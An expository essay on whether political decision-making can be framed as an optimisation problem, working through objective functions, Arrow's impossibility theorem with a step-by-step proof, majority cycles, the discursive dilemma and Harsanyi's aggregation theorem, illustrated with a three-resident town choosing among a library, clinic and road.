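# Political decision-making as an optimisation problem: the case for and against

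## What an optimisation problem is, and three claims about politics

An optimisation problem is a choice among options, under limits, where each option has a single numerical score and the task is to find the one with the highest (or lowest) score. A delivery firm looking for the shortest route past all its customers has such a problem. Economists and planners have often described politics this way, with a government choosing among policies, within the limits of a budget and a constitution, to score highest on some measure of the public good. Others think this description leaves out most of what politics is for. The dispute spans economics, political philosophy and social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' views into joint decisions.

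### The parts of the problem

Every optimisation problem has decision variables, the quantities that the decision-maker controls, such as a tax rate or a number of hospital beds. It has constraints, the limits that a decision must respect, and the options that satisfy all of them make up the feasible set. It has an objective function, the rule that gives every option a number. Between the decision and the number stands a model, a forecast of what each decision would bring about. And somebody needs a method of solution, since a clearly stated problem can still be too large to search. In symbols:

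maximise f(x) over all x in X

Here x is the decision, X the feasible set and f the objective function. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, write the feasible set as a list of inequalities, gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, and equations, hⱼ(x) = 0. For example, a spending limit B becomes cost(x) − B ≤ 0. The objective function f includes a model of what each decision would produce. If m(x) is the outcome the model predicts for decision x, and v gives the worth of an outcome, then f(x) = v(m(x)). Two people who score a policy differently may therefore disagree about the predicted outcome, the worth of that outcome, or both.

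Take a town that has money for exactly one project: a library (L), a clinic (C) or a road (R). Let x_L equal 1 if the town funds the library and 0 if it does not, and define x_C and x_R likewise. The constraint is x_L + x_C + x_R = 1. The objective is f(x) = a·x_L + b·x_C + c·x_R, and the solution is the project with the largest of the three scores a, b and c. Everything except those scores is now in place. The town has three residents, who value the projects as follows, with a higher number for a better project:

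| Resident | Library (L) | Clinic (C) | Road (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Cara | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The town needs a way to decide which project is best. Counting first choices gives a three-way tie, because each resident ranks a different project first. Requiring unanimity doesn't settle it either, because no project is better than another in every resident's view. The town could add up each column, if a point for Ana is worth the same as a point for Cara. It could compare the projects two at a time by majority vote, choose the project whose least satisfied resident does best, or give extra weight to whoever is sickest or poorest, which would require facts that are not in the table. Or perhaps a project is best because a fairly elected council picks it, not because of anything about the project itself. Only some of these readings of "best" supply the missing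 a, b and c.

Choosing which options to compare also takes judgement, and the list of three leaves out a clinic shared with the next town. The choice of constraints also reflects values, as Laufer and colleagues show with a city that wants transport to reach its poorer districts. If the city contracts with private firms, they maximise profit subject to a minimum level of access, whereas a public agency would maximise access subject to a budget. Both versions include access and money, but a profit-maximising firm has no reason to exceed the minimum, so it tends to provide only that much access.

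### Rankings and the numbers behind them

An objective function presupposes a ranking of the options that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A ranking with both properties is called an ordering.

Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options can be represented by numbers. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove this by construction. They assign 1 to the lowest-ranked option (or options, if several tie), remove it, assign 2 to the lowest of what remains, and continue until nothing is left. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is a lowest option at every stage. For Ana this gives the road 1, the clinic 2 and the library 3. Economists call such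 a function a utility function, though the numbers represent only the order of the options. Any transformation that keeps the order represents the same ranking (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2015). Ana's 2, 8 and 9 therefore work as well as 1, 2 and 3, unless one also wants to say that she likes the clinic nearly as much as the library. That is cardinal information, about how much better one option is than another, whereas the ranking itself is ordinal and gives only their order.

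A ranking with a gap or a loop cannot be turned into an objective function. Suppose a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An objective function would need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which no numbers satisfy. Osborne and Rubinstein give two simple ways of combining several orderings, and each can break one of the requirements. Unanimity ranks one option above another only if every criterion agrees. This is transitive but leaves gaps, and in the town example it leaves all three pairs unranked. Majority rule fills the gaps but can produce loops, known as majority cycles.

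A less familiar exception arises when the options vary continuously. Someone choosing among 2,000 cinema seats may care first about sitting far back and only then about sitting to the left, and the construction can number those seats from 1 to 2,000. If both features vary continuously, however, this kind of strict priority has no utility function, even though it is complete and transitive. Each value of the leading feature would need its own stretch of the number line, and the line cannot contain that many separate stretches. A government that put any gain in liberty, however small, ahead of any gain in income would therefore have an ordering but no objective function if both came in continuous amounts.

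All this concerns rankings, but an outsider usually sees only choices. The weak axiom of revealed preference tests whether those choices fit a ranking. It requires that anyone who picks x when y is available never picks y and rejects x from another list containing both. A council fails this test if it funds the library when all three projects are on the list but funds the clinic instead once the road is removed. *Theory of Choice* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2015) states that, for finitely many options, passing the test is equivalent to choosing as if one were looking for the best available option. A council could therefore pass even if none of its members had heard of an objective function.

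People often fail such tests. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire with 36 questions, each a choice between two of nine holiday packages. Of about 1,300 respondents, 15% gave fully transitive answers, and the median respondent broke transitivity in 6 of the 84 possible triples. A quarter broke it on a set of three Paris weekends, two of which were identical except for the order in which their features were listed. This is weak evidence that people lack preferences, because the questionnaire was deliberately long and exhausting, and people who learn of their inconsistencies tend to be embarrassed and revise them. But it does suggest that an ordering is an idealisation even for one person, let alone for a town.

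### From the Pentagon to the whole economy

Writing down an objective and computing the plan that best serves it is a surprisingly recent practice. In 1946 colleagues at the Pentagon challenged the mathematician George Dantzig, then an adviser to the US Air Force Comptroller, to find a faster way of computing schedules for deployment, training and supply. Dantzig (1981) writes in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that his model at first had no objective function. Those in charge issued ground rules, which planners used to narrow an astronomical number of workable plans. By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided to state the objective explicitly as a weighted sum to be minimised subject to linear equations and inequalities. That summer he proposed the simplex method, which moves from corner to neighbouring corner of the feasible set in search of a better score. The National Academy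 of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of Dantzig, cautions against crediting him with the concept of an objective function, which he put to practical use.

In *Linear Programming*, a later memoir, Dantzig says that planners before 1947 did not state general goals because they could not compute how best to meet them. They named means instead. Asked how to win the war, a Navy man would say by building battleships, and an Air Force general would say by building bombers. The computing problem was severe even for small tasks. Assigning 70 people to 70 jobs for the largest total benefit means choosing among 70! arrangements, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰, and a computer checking a billion of them every second since the big bang would not have finished. With the simplex method, a personal computer can find the best arrangement in a moment.

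Economists immediately saw wider uses for the method. Tjalling Koopmans, whom Dantzig visited in June 1947, recognised what it could mean for general economic planning and introduced it to younger colleagues, including Kenneth Arrow, who soon proved the best-known theorem on the difficulty of forming a single social ranking. In the Soviet Union, Leonid Kantorovich had reached similar ideas in 1939, but they received little notice. Dantzig said in an interview quoted in The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization* that one only had to rename the rows and columns to turn a military problem into an economic or industrial one. When he presented the method to the Econometric Society, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. John von Neumann replied from the audience that Dantzig had stated his axioms and that the method should be used only where they hold.

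That reply is a good test to apply to politics, where Dantzig had high hopes for optimisation. He called the ability to state general objectives and then find optimal policies a revolutionary development. In the abstract to a later version of the *Reminiscences*, Dantzig (1983) attributed the ad hoc character of real planning to the many special-interest groups with their multiple objectives, and wanted a more disciplined infrastructure for decisions. Planners see these groups as an obstacle to solving the problem, whereas most political theorists see the groups' conflicting aims as the problem to be solved.

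The economist Amartya Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), likened "doing optimization exercises with an arbitrary objective function for a society" to crooning about an imaginary motherland. He was criticising the arbitrariness of the objective. His book is about how the aims of collective action should relate to what a society's members want, and he insists in the preface that economics alone cannot settle that. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs. Sophists, Economists and Calculators*, which quotes the line, asks in what sense a society pursues an objective at all if it is not a separate being that makes decisions. It also concedes that societies make choices anyway, often by quite disorganised processes, just as the town will end up with a library, a clinic or a road whether or not it has an objective function.

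### Three claims that often travel together

Someone who calls politics an optimisation problem may be making any of these claims:

- Descriptive: political institutions behave as if they maximise something.
- Evaluative: an objective function is the right standard for judging policies.
- Procedural: governments should decide by stating an objective and solving for it.

Each of the three claims could be true while the other two are false, but they are easy to confuse because the same formula can express all of them.

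Suppose that every year the town council makes the choices that would maximise the mayor's share of the vote. The descriptive claim is then true of this council, but it does not follow that vote share, or any other score, is the right measure of its decisions. A decision may instead be right because it violates nobody's rights and everyone had an equal say in it. It also does not follow that the council ought to make its decisions by calculation.

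The descriptive claim is trivial if any objective is allowed because, as Laufer and colleagues point out, any decision can be presented as the solution to some optimisation problem. If the council's chosen project is given a score of 1 and the others 0, the council has maximised the score. The claim has content only if one objective, preferably named in advance, explains many choices, including some that could have contradicted it.

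Now suppose instead that the residents' total wellbeing is the correct standard, but that the council's choices follow no stable ranking and it would do worse if it tried to compute the best option. For example, its forecasts might be poor, and lobbyists might spend the year fighting over the formula. Open debate and a few rules of thumb would then produce more wellbeing. In this case the evaluative claim is true, and the procedural claim fails by the standard that the evaluative claim supplies.

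The procedural claim can also hold on its own. Even if no formula captures the public good and the council has been deciding erratically, the factions might still have good reason to agree on a published formula and abide by it, as they would by a treaty. Everyone could check the arithmetic, and the mayor could no longer grant roads to friends who asked for them. This argument for calculating rests on openness and restraint, and doesn't require the score to measure how good a project is.

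Different evidence bears on each claim. Voting records and budgets can be evidence against the descriptive claim without affecting the evaluative claim. A proof that no acceptable rule yields a social ordering would undermine many versions of the evaluative claim, but not the descriptive claim, because parties could still be maximising votes. The record of governments that have tried optimisation is important evidence about the procedural claim.

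The full framing asserts all three claims together, and for that it needs a good many premises:

- Someone can list the options, and the decision-maker controls the choice among them.
- Society has one ordering of outcomes, without gaps or loops, and an objective function that represents it.
- Where the objective adds up gains and losses, welfare is comparable between people, and goods as unlike as safety and beauty share a scale.
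- Institutions in fact choose as that objective would require, or as some other stable objective would.
- People can settle their goals and write them down before they work out the means.
- The model goes on forecasting correctly once people respond to the policy, and to the formula behind it.
- Rights, equal say and legitimacy fit inside the problem, as terms in the objective or as constraints.

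## Whether many rankings can yield one social ranking

The town's three residents know what they want, but the town still has no scores for its projects. One obvious way to rank the projects is to compare them two at a time by majority vote. The library beats the clinic by two votes to one, with Ana and Cara preferring it. The clinic beats the road by two to one, with Ana and Ben in favour. The road beats the library by two to one, with Ben and Cara in favour.

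The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of majority cycle in 1785. Whichever project the town funds, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative. The majority therefore has no favourite, even though each resident does, so there is nothing to maximise. A tie would be less of a problem, because all three projects would then be equally good and the town could fund any of them.

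The fault may lie with majority voting. Condorcet, Jean-Charles de Borda and several later writers examined voting rules one by one and found different defects. Kenneth Arrow instead listed some properties that any acceptable rule should have and asked which rules have them all.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose there are n people. Write x ≽ᵢ y if person i finds option x at least as good as option y, and x ≻ᵢ y if i strictly prefers x. Each person's ranking is an ordering, possibly with ties. A social welfare function in Arrow's sense is a rule f that takes everybody's rankings and returns a social ranking, written ≽ without a subscript. It works on rankings, so Ana's scores of 9, 8 and 2 count only as "library, clinic, road". Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia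 of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now standard form:

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever people's rankings turn out to be | f is defined for every list of orderings (≽₁, …, ≽ₙ) |
| Social ordering | The result is complete and transitive | For all x, y, z: x ≽ y or y ≽ x; and if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z |
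| Pareto condition | If everyone prefers x to y, so does society | If x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How society ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y | If ≽ᵢ and ≽ᵢ′ agree on x and y for every i, then ≽ and ≽′ agree on x and y |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences always prevail | There is no person d such that, for all x and y and every list of orderings, x ≻_d y implies x ≻ y |

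Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people. With only two options, majority rule satisfies all five.

A society can still arrive at an ordering under the theorem. If Cara shared Ana's ranking, for example, majority voting would put the library first, the clinic second and the road third. Arrow ruled out a method that is guaranteed to work whatever people's preferences turn out to be. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) connects the theorem to the cycle with a procedure that finds, for any non-dictatorial rule, a set of rankings that produces a contradiction, much as Condorcet did for majority voting.

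### A proof

The first proof in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) takes patience to follow but no mathematics. The version below applies it to the town. It assumes that a rule satisfies the first four conditions and shows that the rule has a dictator.

**Step 1. If every resident puts the clinic either first or last, society must also put it first or last.** Suppose instead that society places it in between, with L ≽ C and C ≽ R. (The case with the library and the road swapped is the same.) Let every resident who doesn't prefer the road to the library switch those two, leaving the clinic where it is. Since the clinic is at the very top or bottom of each ranking, the switch doesn't change how anyone ranks it against the library or the road. By independence, society still has L ≽ C and C ≽ R, and by transitivity L ≽ R. But everyone now prefers the road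 to the library, so the Pareto condition requires R ≻ L, which contradicts L ≽ R.

**Step 2. Some resident can move the clinic from the bottom of the social ranking to the top.** Suppose all three residents put the clinic last. By the Pareto condition, it is also last in the social ranking. Now suppose Ana, then Ben, then Cara moves it from last place to first. After all three moves, it is first in the social ranking. By Step 1 it is never in the middle, so it must jump from bottom to top when one of the residents moves it. Suppose that resident is Ben.

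**Step 3. Ben decides between the library and the road.** Suppose Ben ranks the library first, the clinic second and the road third. Ana keeps the clinic first, Cara keeps it last, and both may rank the library and the road however they like. Everyone ranks the library against the clinic as they did just before Ben's move in Step 2, when society put the clinic last, so L ≻ C. Everyone ranks the clinic against the road as they did just after Ben's move, when society put the clinic first, so C ≻ R. By transitivity, L ≻ R, however Ana and Cara rank those two projects. By independence, the clinic's position doesn't affect this comparison, so society prefers the library to the road whenever Ben does. The same argument with the two projects swapped shows that society prefers the road to the library whenever Ben does.

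**Step 4. Ben decides everything else too.** Repeating the first three steps with the road as the project that moves shows that one person decides between the library and the clinic. That person must be Ben, because the social ranking of these two projects reversed in Step 2 when only Ben's ranking changed. Repeating the steps with the library as the project that moves shows that Ben also decides the last pair, the clinic and the road. Ben is therefore a dictator, which violates the fifth condition.

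The argument works for any finite number of residents, not just three. Bonifacio (2026) explains in *Dictatorial profiles* that with infinitely many people, the other four conditions need not produce an individual dictator. There must be at least three options because the argument repeatedly uses a third to connect the other two.

### The price of dropping a condition

Each condition looks mild by itself, so anyone who wants a social ordering will ask which one to give up.

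Unrestricted domain is the natural condition to relax when people's preferences have a known pattern. Suppose the town has settled on a library and must choose a budget of 1, 2 or 3 million. Ana's favourite is 1, Ben's is 2 and Cara's is 3, and each likes a budget less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Such rankings are called single-peaked. Ben and Cara vote for 2 over 1, and Ana and Ben vote for 2 over 3, so 2 beats both alternatives. In general, a budget smaller than the median voter's favourite loses to it, because everyone whose favourite is at least as large as the median voter's opposes the smaller budget, and they form a majority. Larger budgets lose for the same reason. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters and single-peaked rankings, majority rule always gives an ordering with the median voter's favourite at the top. With an even number,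 ties can make the result intransitive, but adding a fixed "phantom" ballot restores transitivity.

The rankings of the library, clinic and road are not single-peaked along any line. If they were, nobody would rank the middle option last. But Ana ranks the road last, Ben the library and Cara the clinic, so no project can go in the middle. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, recommends checking this by hand for Condorcet's example.

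Majority rule can cycle even when preferences are simple and predictable. Suppose the three residents are dividing 100 coins and each cares only about getting more. A division of 50 for Ana, 50 for Ben and nothing for Cara loses to one of 60, 0 and 40, which Ana and Cara prefer. That loses to 0, 30 and 70, which Ben and Cara prefer, and that in turn loses to the original division, which Ana and Ben prefer. Much of politics concerns who gets what, and single-peakedness is least dependable in these disputes, where a planner would most like to rely on it.

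Some political theorists hope that discussion will help by leading people to see an issue along the same dimension, even if they still disagree about where to stand on it, and there is some evidence that it can. In *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, published in the philosophy journal *Crítica*, Jon Elster accepts that discussion may remove selfish preferences but doubts that this would eliminate cycles, because people who care about the environment or future generations can fight as hard as people defending their incomes.

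Dropping independence allows Borda's method, which gives each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking. It always yields an ordering, but in the town that ordering is a three-way tie, since each project comes first, second and third once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an election that shows the method's weakness. Voter 1 ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and voters 2 and 3 rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If voter 1 then moves B to last place, B's total falls to 9 and A wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

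Voter 1 therefore has a reason to misreport, and Borda is said to have replied that he meant his scheme for honest people. Even if everyone is honest, the comparison of A with B now depends on what people think of C and D. Whether that is a defect is disputed. Arrow wanted social decisions to rest on observable preferences, and people's preferences among unavailable options can't be observed. The political scientist Gerry Mackie answers that an option can be "irrelevant" in Arrow's sense but highly relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 US presidential election, independence required society's ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush not to depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot. Fairness creates a similar problem, because to know whether Ann or Bob envies the other's share, one must ask how each would like the swapped allocation, even if nobody proposes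 to swap.

People can also provide more information by giving grades. The town could treat its table of scores as grades and rank the projects by their median grade. The clinic's grades are 8, 10 and 0, with a median of 8. The library's median is 6 and the road's is 4, so the clinic wins. With an odd number of voters, median grading satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that his framework had left this possibility out. Median grading works only if people mean roughly the same thing by a grade. If one resident's 8 might be another's 4, the grades carry no more information than the rankings did, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Cardinal measures of welfare can also avoid the impossibility, but Amartya Sen proved that they do so only if they are comparable between people.

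The remaining condition is that the social ranking be complete and transitive. Unanimity gives up completeness but, as Elster points out, it ranks very few pairs of options, and in the town it ranks none. Calling the unranked options "tied" restores completeness but can violate transitivity. Suppose the three residents' rankings were L, C, R; C, L, R; and L, R, C. All three prefer the library to the road, but they disagree about library against clinic and about clinic against road, so the town would have to call each of those pairs a tie. The library would then be exactly as good as the clinic, and the clinic exactly as good as the road, but the library would be better than the road.

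One could relax Arrow's conditions by requiring only strict social preferences to be transitive. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that the rules that meet this weaker condition and Arrow's other requirements are all oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the unanimous strict preference of some group settles any comparison, and any member of the group can block a strict social preference opposite to their own. If the group includes everyone, the rule will seldom rank one option above another. A smaller group makes more comparisons possible but gives fewer people a say, and a group of one is Arrow's dictator.

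A different response is that Arrow asked for too much by considering preferences that nobody holds. Ian Little argued in 1952 that if tastes changed there would be "a new world and a new order", and that the new social ranking need bear no particular relation to the old. The town has only one set of residents and needs to rank projects for them as they are. This argument was taken to support Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, whose kind of social welfare function uses welfare levels and need not be consistent across different possible preferences. The reply escapes Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't give the town a way to rank the projects, because someone still has to judge whose gains matter more, and the residents' rankings don't contain that judgement.

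### Whether a group needs an ordering

All these repairs rest on the assumption that a social ordering is worth having, which the economist James Buchanan (1954) thought mistaken. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, he argued that calling a group rational or irrational credits it with "an organic existence apart from that of its individual components". In his view, only individuals have goals, so inconsistent group decisions are not a failure of reason.

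Buchanan and Tullock (1962) developed the point in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They treated a group decision as whatever results when individual choices go through agreed rules, and saw no reason to expect order in the results or to think order desirable if one could get it. An economist may stipulate some goals for society and call a policy rational if it serves them. But this is useful only when people widely share the goals and also agree on how to settle conflicts between them, and then there is little left for politics to do. On this view, the town's cycle is no more irrational than a chess tournament in which Ana beats Ben, Ben beats Cara and Cara beats Ana.

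Buchanan even saw an advantage in cycles. If some majority can always overturn the last decision, the losers have a reason to keep arguing, and no fixed majority can impose its will permanently.

Arrow replied in the second edition of his book, in 1963, that by "collective rationality" he had meant only that a society's choices fit an ordering, not that society has a mind. He also gave a new reason for wanting such an ordering, which is that without one the outcome depends on the path a group takes to reach it. If the town votes first on library against clinic and then sets the winner against the road, the road wins. If it starts with clinic against road, the library wins, and if it starts with road against library, the clinic wins. The residents' preferences are the same each time, so whoever sets the order of votes decides which project wins.

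This is a good answer because it should trouble an individualist as much as anyone. Buchanan wanted rules that give no person arbitrary power over the others, and when there is a cycle, the chair has that power. The answer does not fully justify demanding an ordering, since Charles Plott later showed that transitive strict preferences are enough to make the final choice independent of the path. But by Gibbard's result, relaxing the demand that far leads to oligarchy. Buchanan and Tullock could say that people should agree beforehand on how to set the order of votes. Arrow had noticed this too, and observed that Buchanan and Tullock made choosing a constitution the central step in social choice. If the test for constitutions is unanimity, Elster's complaint applies there as well, because unanimity will leave most pairs of constitutions unranked.

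The economist Andy Denis is much harsher on Buchanan in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2017). He says that Buchanan read something mystical into a word that Arrow had defined plainly, and then used Arrow's definition himself in another article later that year. Denis also rejects the defence of cycles, because an ordering ranks the options open to a group today, and the group can still rank them differently tomorrow, when it has learned more or changed its mind. The town could fund the clinic this year based on a consistent ranking and still reopen the question next year.

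Denis is right on both points, but they weaken Buchanan and Tullock's chapter less than the 1954 article. Buchanan and Tullock understood well enough what an ordering is and asked why a group should have one. The best reason on offer is that, without one, the outcome can depend on the path of votes. That is a reason to fear manipulation, but it doesn't show that a correct social ranking exists.

The dispute also matters for planning. In *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, Boettke and Leeson combine Arrow's theorem with Friedrich Hayek's argument that a coherent economic plan presupposes an agreed ranking of everyone's needs. They conclude that democratic planning needs a ranking that democracy cannot supply, while markets let people pursue different ends without ranking them. Denis objects that Arrow treated the market as another method of social choice and held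 that it fails the same test, because the allocation of goods is a collective result even if nobody intended it. Both views can be right, since markets operate without a social ranking, but anyone who claims that a market outcome is best for society relies on one.

Buchanan's argument is more discouraging than Arrow's for someone who hopes to build an objective function from citizens' rankings. Arrow left open the possibility of weakening a condition or gathering more information, but if Buchanan is right, there is no social ranking for the function to represent.

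### How often majorities go round in circles

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used the theorem to argue that talk of a "popular will" is meaningless, since no acceptable voting method can reliably reveal one, and that political outcomes are often arbitrary. On his account, democracy offers voters only the chance to remove bad politicians from office. Scholars outside political science also used the argument, including the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1989.

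Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) is a book-length reply. According to Patty and Penn's *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, Mackie re-examines the published examples of real cycles and tries to show that virtually every one rests on an error. Mackie also denies that Arrow's conditions describe actual politics, and calls the theorem "an abstract limit case".

Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle occurs only if their rankings are L-C-R, C-R-L and R-L-C in some order, or the three reversed rankings in some order, which makes 12 cases. If every combination were equally likely, a cycle would occur about 5.6% of the time. This figure approaches 9% for a very large electorate, and it rises with the number of options. But real voters don't rank options at random. Cycles should be rarer than this where most voters see politics from left to right, though they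 are the normal case when voters are dividing money, as in the example of the coins.

A legislature rarely votes on every pair of options, so a cycle can exist without appearing in the minutes, and anyone who claims to have found one usually has to reconstruct how members would have voted on a pair that never came up. Mackie's criticism is therefore strong against Riker's examples but weaker as proof that cycles are uncommon. Riker still needs the examples, because the theorem establishes only that every acceptable rule can fail for some set of preferences, and the claim that politics is generally arbitrary requires evidence that such preferences are common.

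Patty and Penn think both sides are wrong. They think the defining problem of politics is that competing goals are hard to reconcile, and that this is why a group needs legitimate ways of choosing when its preferences don't determine a choice.

Elster's article suggests a more measured conclusion than Riker's. Elster asks whether it makes sense to treat a political system as a single rational actor that forms goals through democratic politics, gathers facts about how to reach them and carries out the best policy. People misreport their preferences, conceal what they know and pursue their own interests when they are supposed to carry out decisions. Even if everybody were honest, Arrow's problem would remain, and so would the difficulty of collecting knowledge that people can't easily put into words. Yet Elster does not think that political decisions are generally arbitrary. It is hard to believe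 that, given the same individual preferences, the welfare state might not have arisen, though its timing and details could easily have been different.

How closely an actual political system resembles a single rational actor therefore depends on how honest and how divided its citizens are, how well the state can gather information and how much it is trying to do. Elster adds that Soviet-type systems saw themselves as unitary actors but may have resembled one less than pluralist democracies did, because such ambitious goals encouraged so much deception. He thinks justice should guide the fundamental choices, with rational calculation in a secondary role.

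### Consistent judges, inconsistent court

Groups have to agree on reasons as well as on what to do, and majority voting can fail on reasons too. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
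|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A court can hold by majority that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant is not liable, even though every judge is consistent. This is the discursive dilemma, which grew out of work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in the 1980s. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no method can at once accept every consistent set of individual judgements, treat all members alike, settle each question by applying the same rule to the members' answers to it, and always give complete and consistent group judgements.

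The court can still be consistent if it votes only on the two premises and deduces the verdict, in which case the defendant is liable although two of the three judges think otherwise. Or it could vote only on the verdict and let the defendant go, but then it cannot give the majority's view on both premises as its reasons. List and Pettit conclude that a group can be made to reason consistently, as a single agent would, provided that it sometimes overrules a majority of its members on particular questions. This counts against Buchanan's claim that only individuals can be consistent.

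Budgets run into the same difficulty. Suppose a town council has three members, Ana, Ben and Cara, and can build a clinic only if it raises taxes or cuts road spending. Ana wants the clinic, no tax rise and a cut in road spending. Ben wants no clinic, no tax rise and no cut. Cara wants the clinic, a tax rise and no cut. Each of these budgets balances, but there are majorities for building the clinic, against raising taxes and against cutting road spending, and those three decisions together lie outside the feasible set. If the council treats earlier votes as binding, the first two decisions settle the third against the majority's wishes, so the order of the votes determines which majority loses. The council could avoid this by voting on whole budgets, but majority votes between three budgets can produce a cycle.

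## Adding up welfare across people

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings, but the town's table also records how strongly each resident feels. The simplest way to use this information is to add up each column.

| | Library | Clinic | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total with Cara's scores doubled | 22 | 18 | 26 |

The clinic has the highest total, but it leaves Cara with nothing. A town that wanted its worst-off resident to do as well as possible would build the road. This rule is called maximin because it maximises the minimum.

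Adding the scores also assumes that a point stands for the same amount of welfare for everyone. If each of Cara's points stands for twice as much welfare as one of Ana's or Ben's, her scores should be doubled, and then the road wins. Doubling preserves the order of Cara's scores and the relative size of the gaps between them, so nothing she does on her own behalf could show whether they should be doubled.

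Economists call such judgements interpersonal comparisons. Maximising the total requires comparing people's gains, whereas maximin requires comparing their welfare levels. Adding 100 to all of Cara's scores leaves the clinic with the highest total, but it changes the maximin choice from the road to the clinic, because Cara is no longer the worst-off resident under the clinic option.

### Bergson and Samuelson's social welfare function

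In 1938 Abram Bergson proposed a social welfare function based on people's welfare levels, and Paul Samuelson developed the idea in the 1940s. Economists write its individualistic form as W(u₁, …, uₙ), where uᵢ is person i's welfare and W never falls when somebody's welfare rises. The total, the minimum and the product are all functions of this kind. The product is 54 for the library, 0 for the clinic and 80 for the road.

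Samuelson held that ordinal information was enough for this purpose. If we double the numbers for Cara's welfare, the formula for W can halve them, and the social ranking stays the same. The formula then contains the judgement about how much her gains matter. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) connects Samuelson's outlook with the logical positivists, who thought that only verifiable statements had meaning, and calls the influence of such ideas on welfare economics harmful.

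Bergson and Samuelson left open which values W should express, and John Harsanyi tried to narrow the choice.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued that W must be a weighted sum. His argument relies on how people rank risky options. Suppose the town could also draw lots between projects, and that Ana is indifferent between the clinic for certain and a draw with a 6/7 chance of the library and a 1/7 chance of the road. Her scores fit this indifference, because the draw's expected score is 6/7 × 9 + 1/7 × 2 = 8, the same as the clinic's score. Numbers that represent someone's ranking of lotteries in this way are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them are not.

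The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- Society's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. This is known as Pareto indifference.

The axioms require an ordering of lotteries that is continuous and independent. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking. Independence means that if Ana prefers the library to the clinic, she also prefers a coin toss between the library and the road to one between the clinic and the road.

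Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give the conclusion as

v = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ + b

where v is society's utility function, vᵢ is person i's, and the a's and b are constants. The weights could be zero or negative. They must all be positive if society also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. In a version for two people, Ana and Ben, each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. S(a, b) is the social utility of an outcome that gives Ana utility a and Ben utility b, with S(0, 0) set to 0.

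**Step 1. Social utility splits into a part for Ana and a part for Ben.** Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ana a and Ben b, and tails gives them both 0. In the other, heads gives Ana a and Ben 0, and tails gives Ana 0 and Ben b. Either way, Ana has an even chance of a and Ben has an even chance of b. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so society is too:

½S(a, b) + ½S(0, 0) = ½S(a, 0) + ½S(0, b)

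Since S(0, 0) = 0, it follows that S(a, b) = S(a, 0) + S(0, b).

**Step 2. Each part is proportional to that person's utility.** Ana is indifferent between utility a for certain and a lottery that gives her best outcome with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Ben gets 0 in every case, he is indifferent too, so S(a, 0) = a × S(1, 0). By the same reasoning, S(0, b) = b × S(0, 1). Therefore:

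S(a, b) = a × S(1, 0) + b × S(0, 1)

This is a weighted sum, with S(1, 0) as Ana's weight and S(0, 1) as Ben's.

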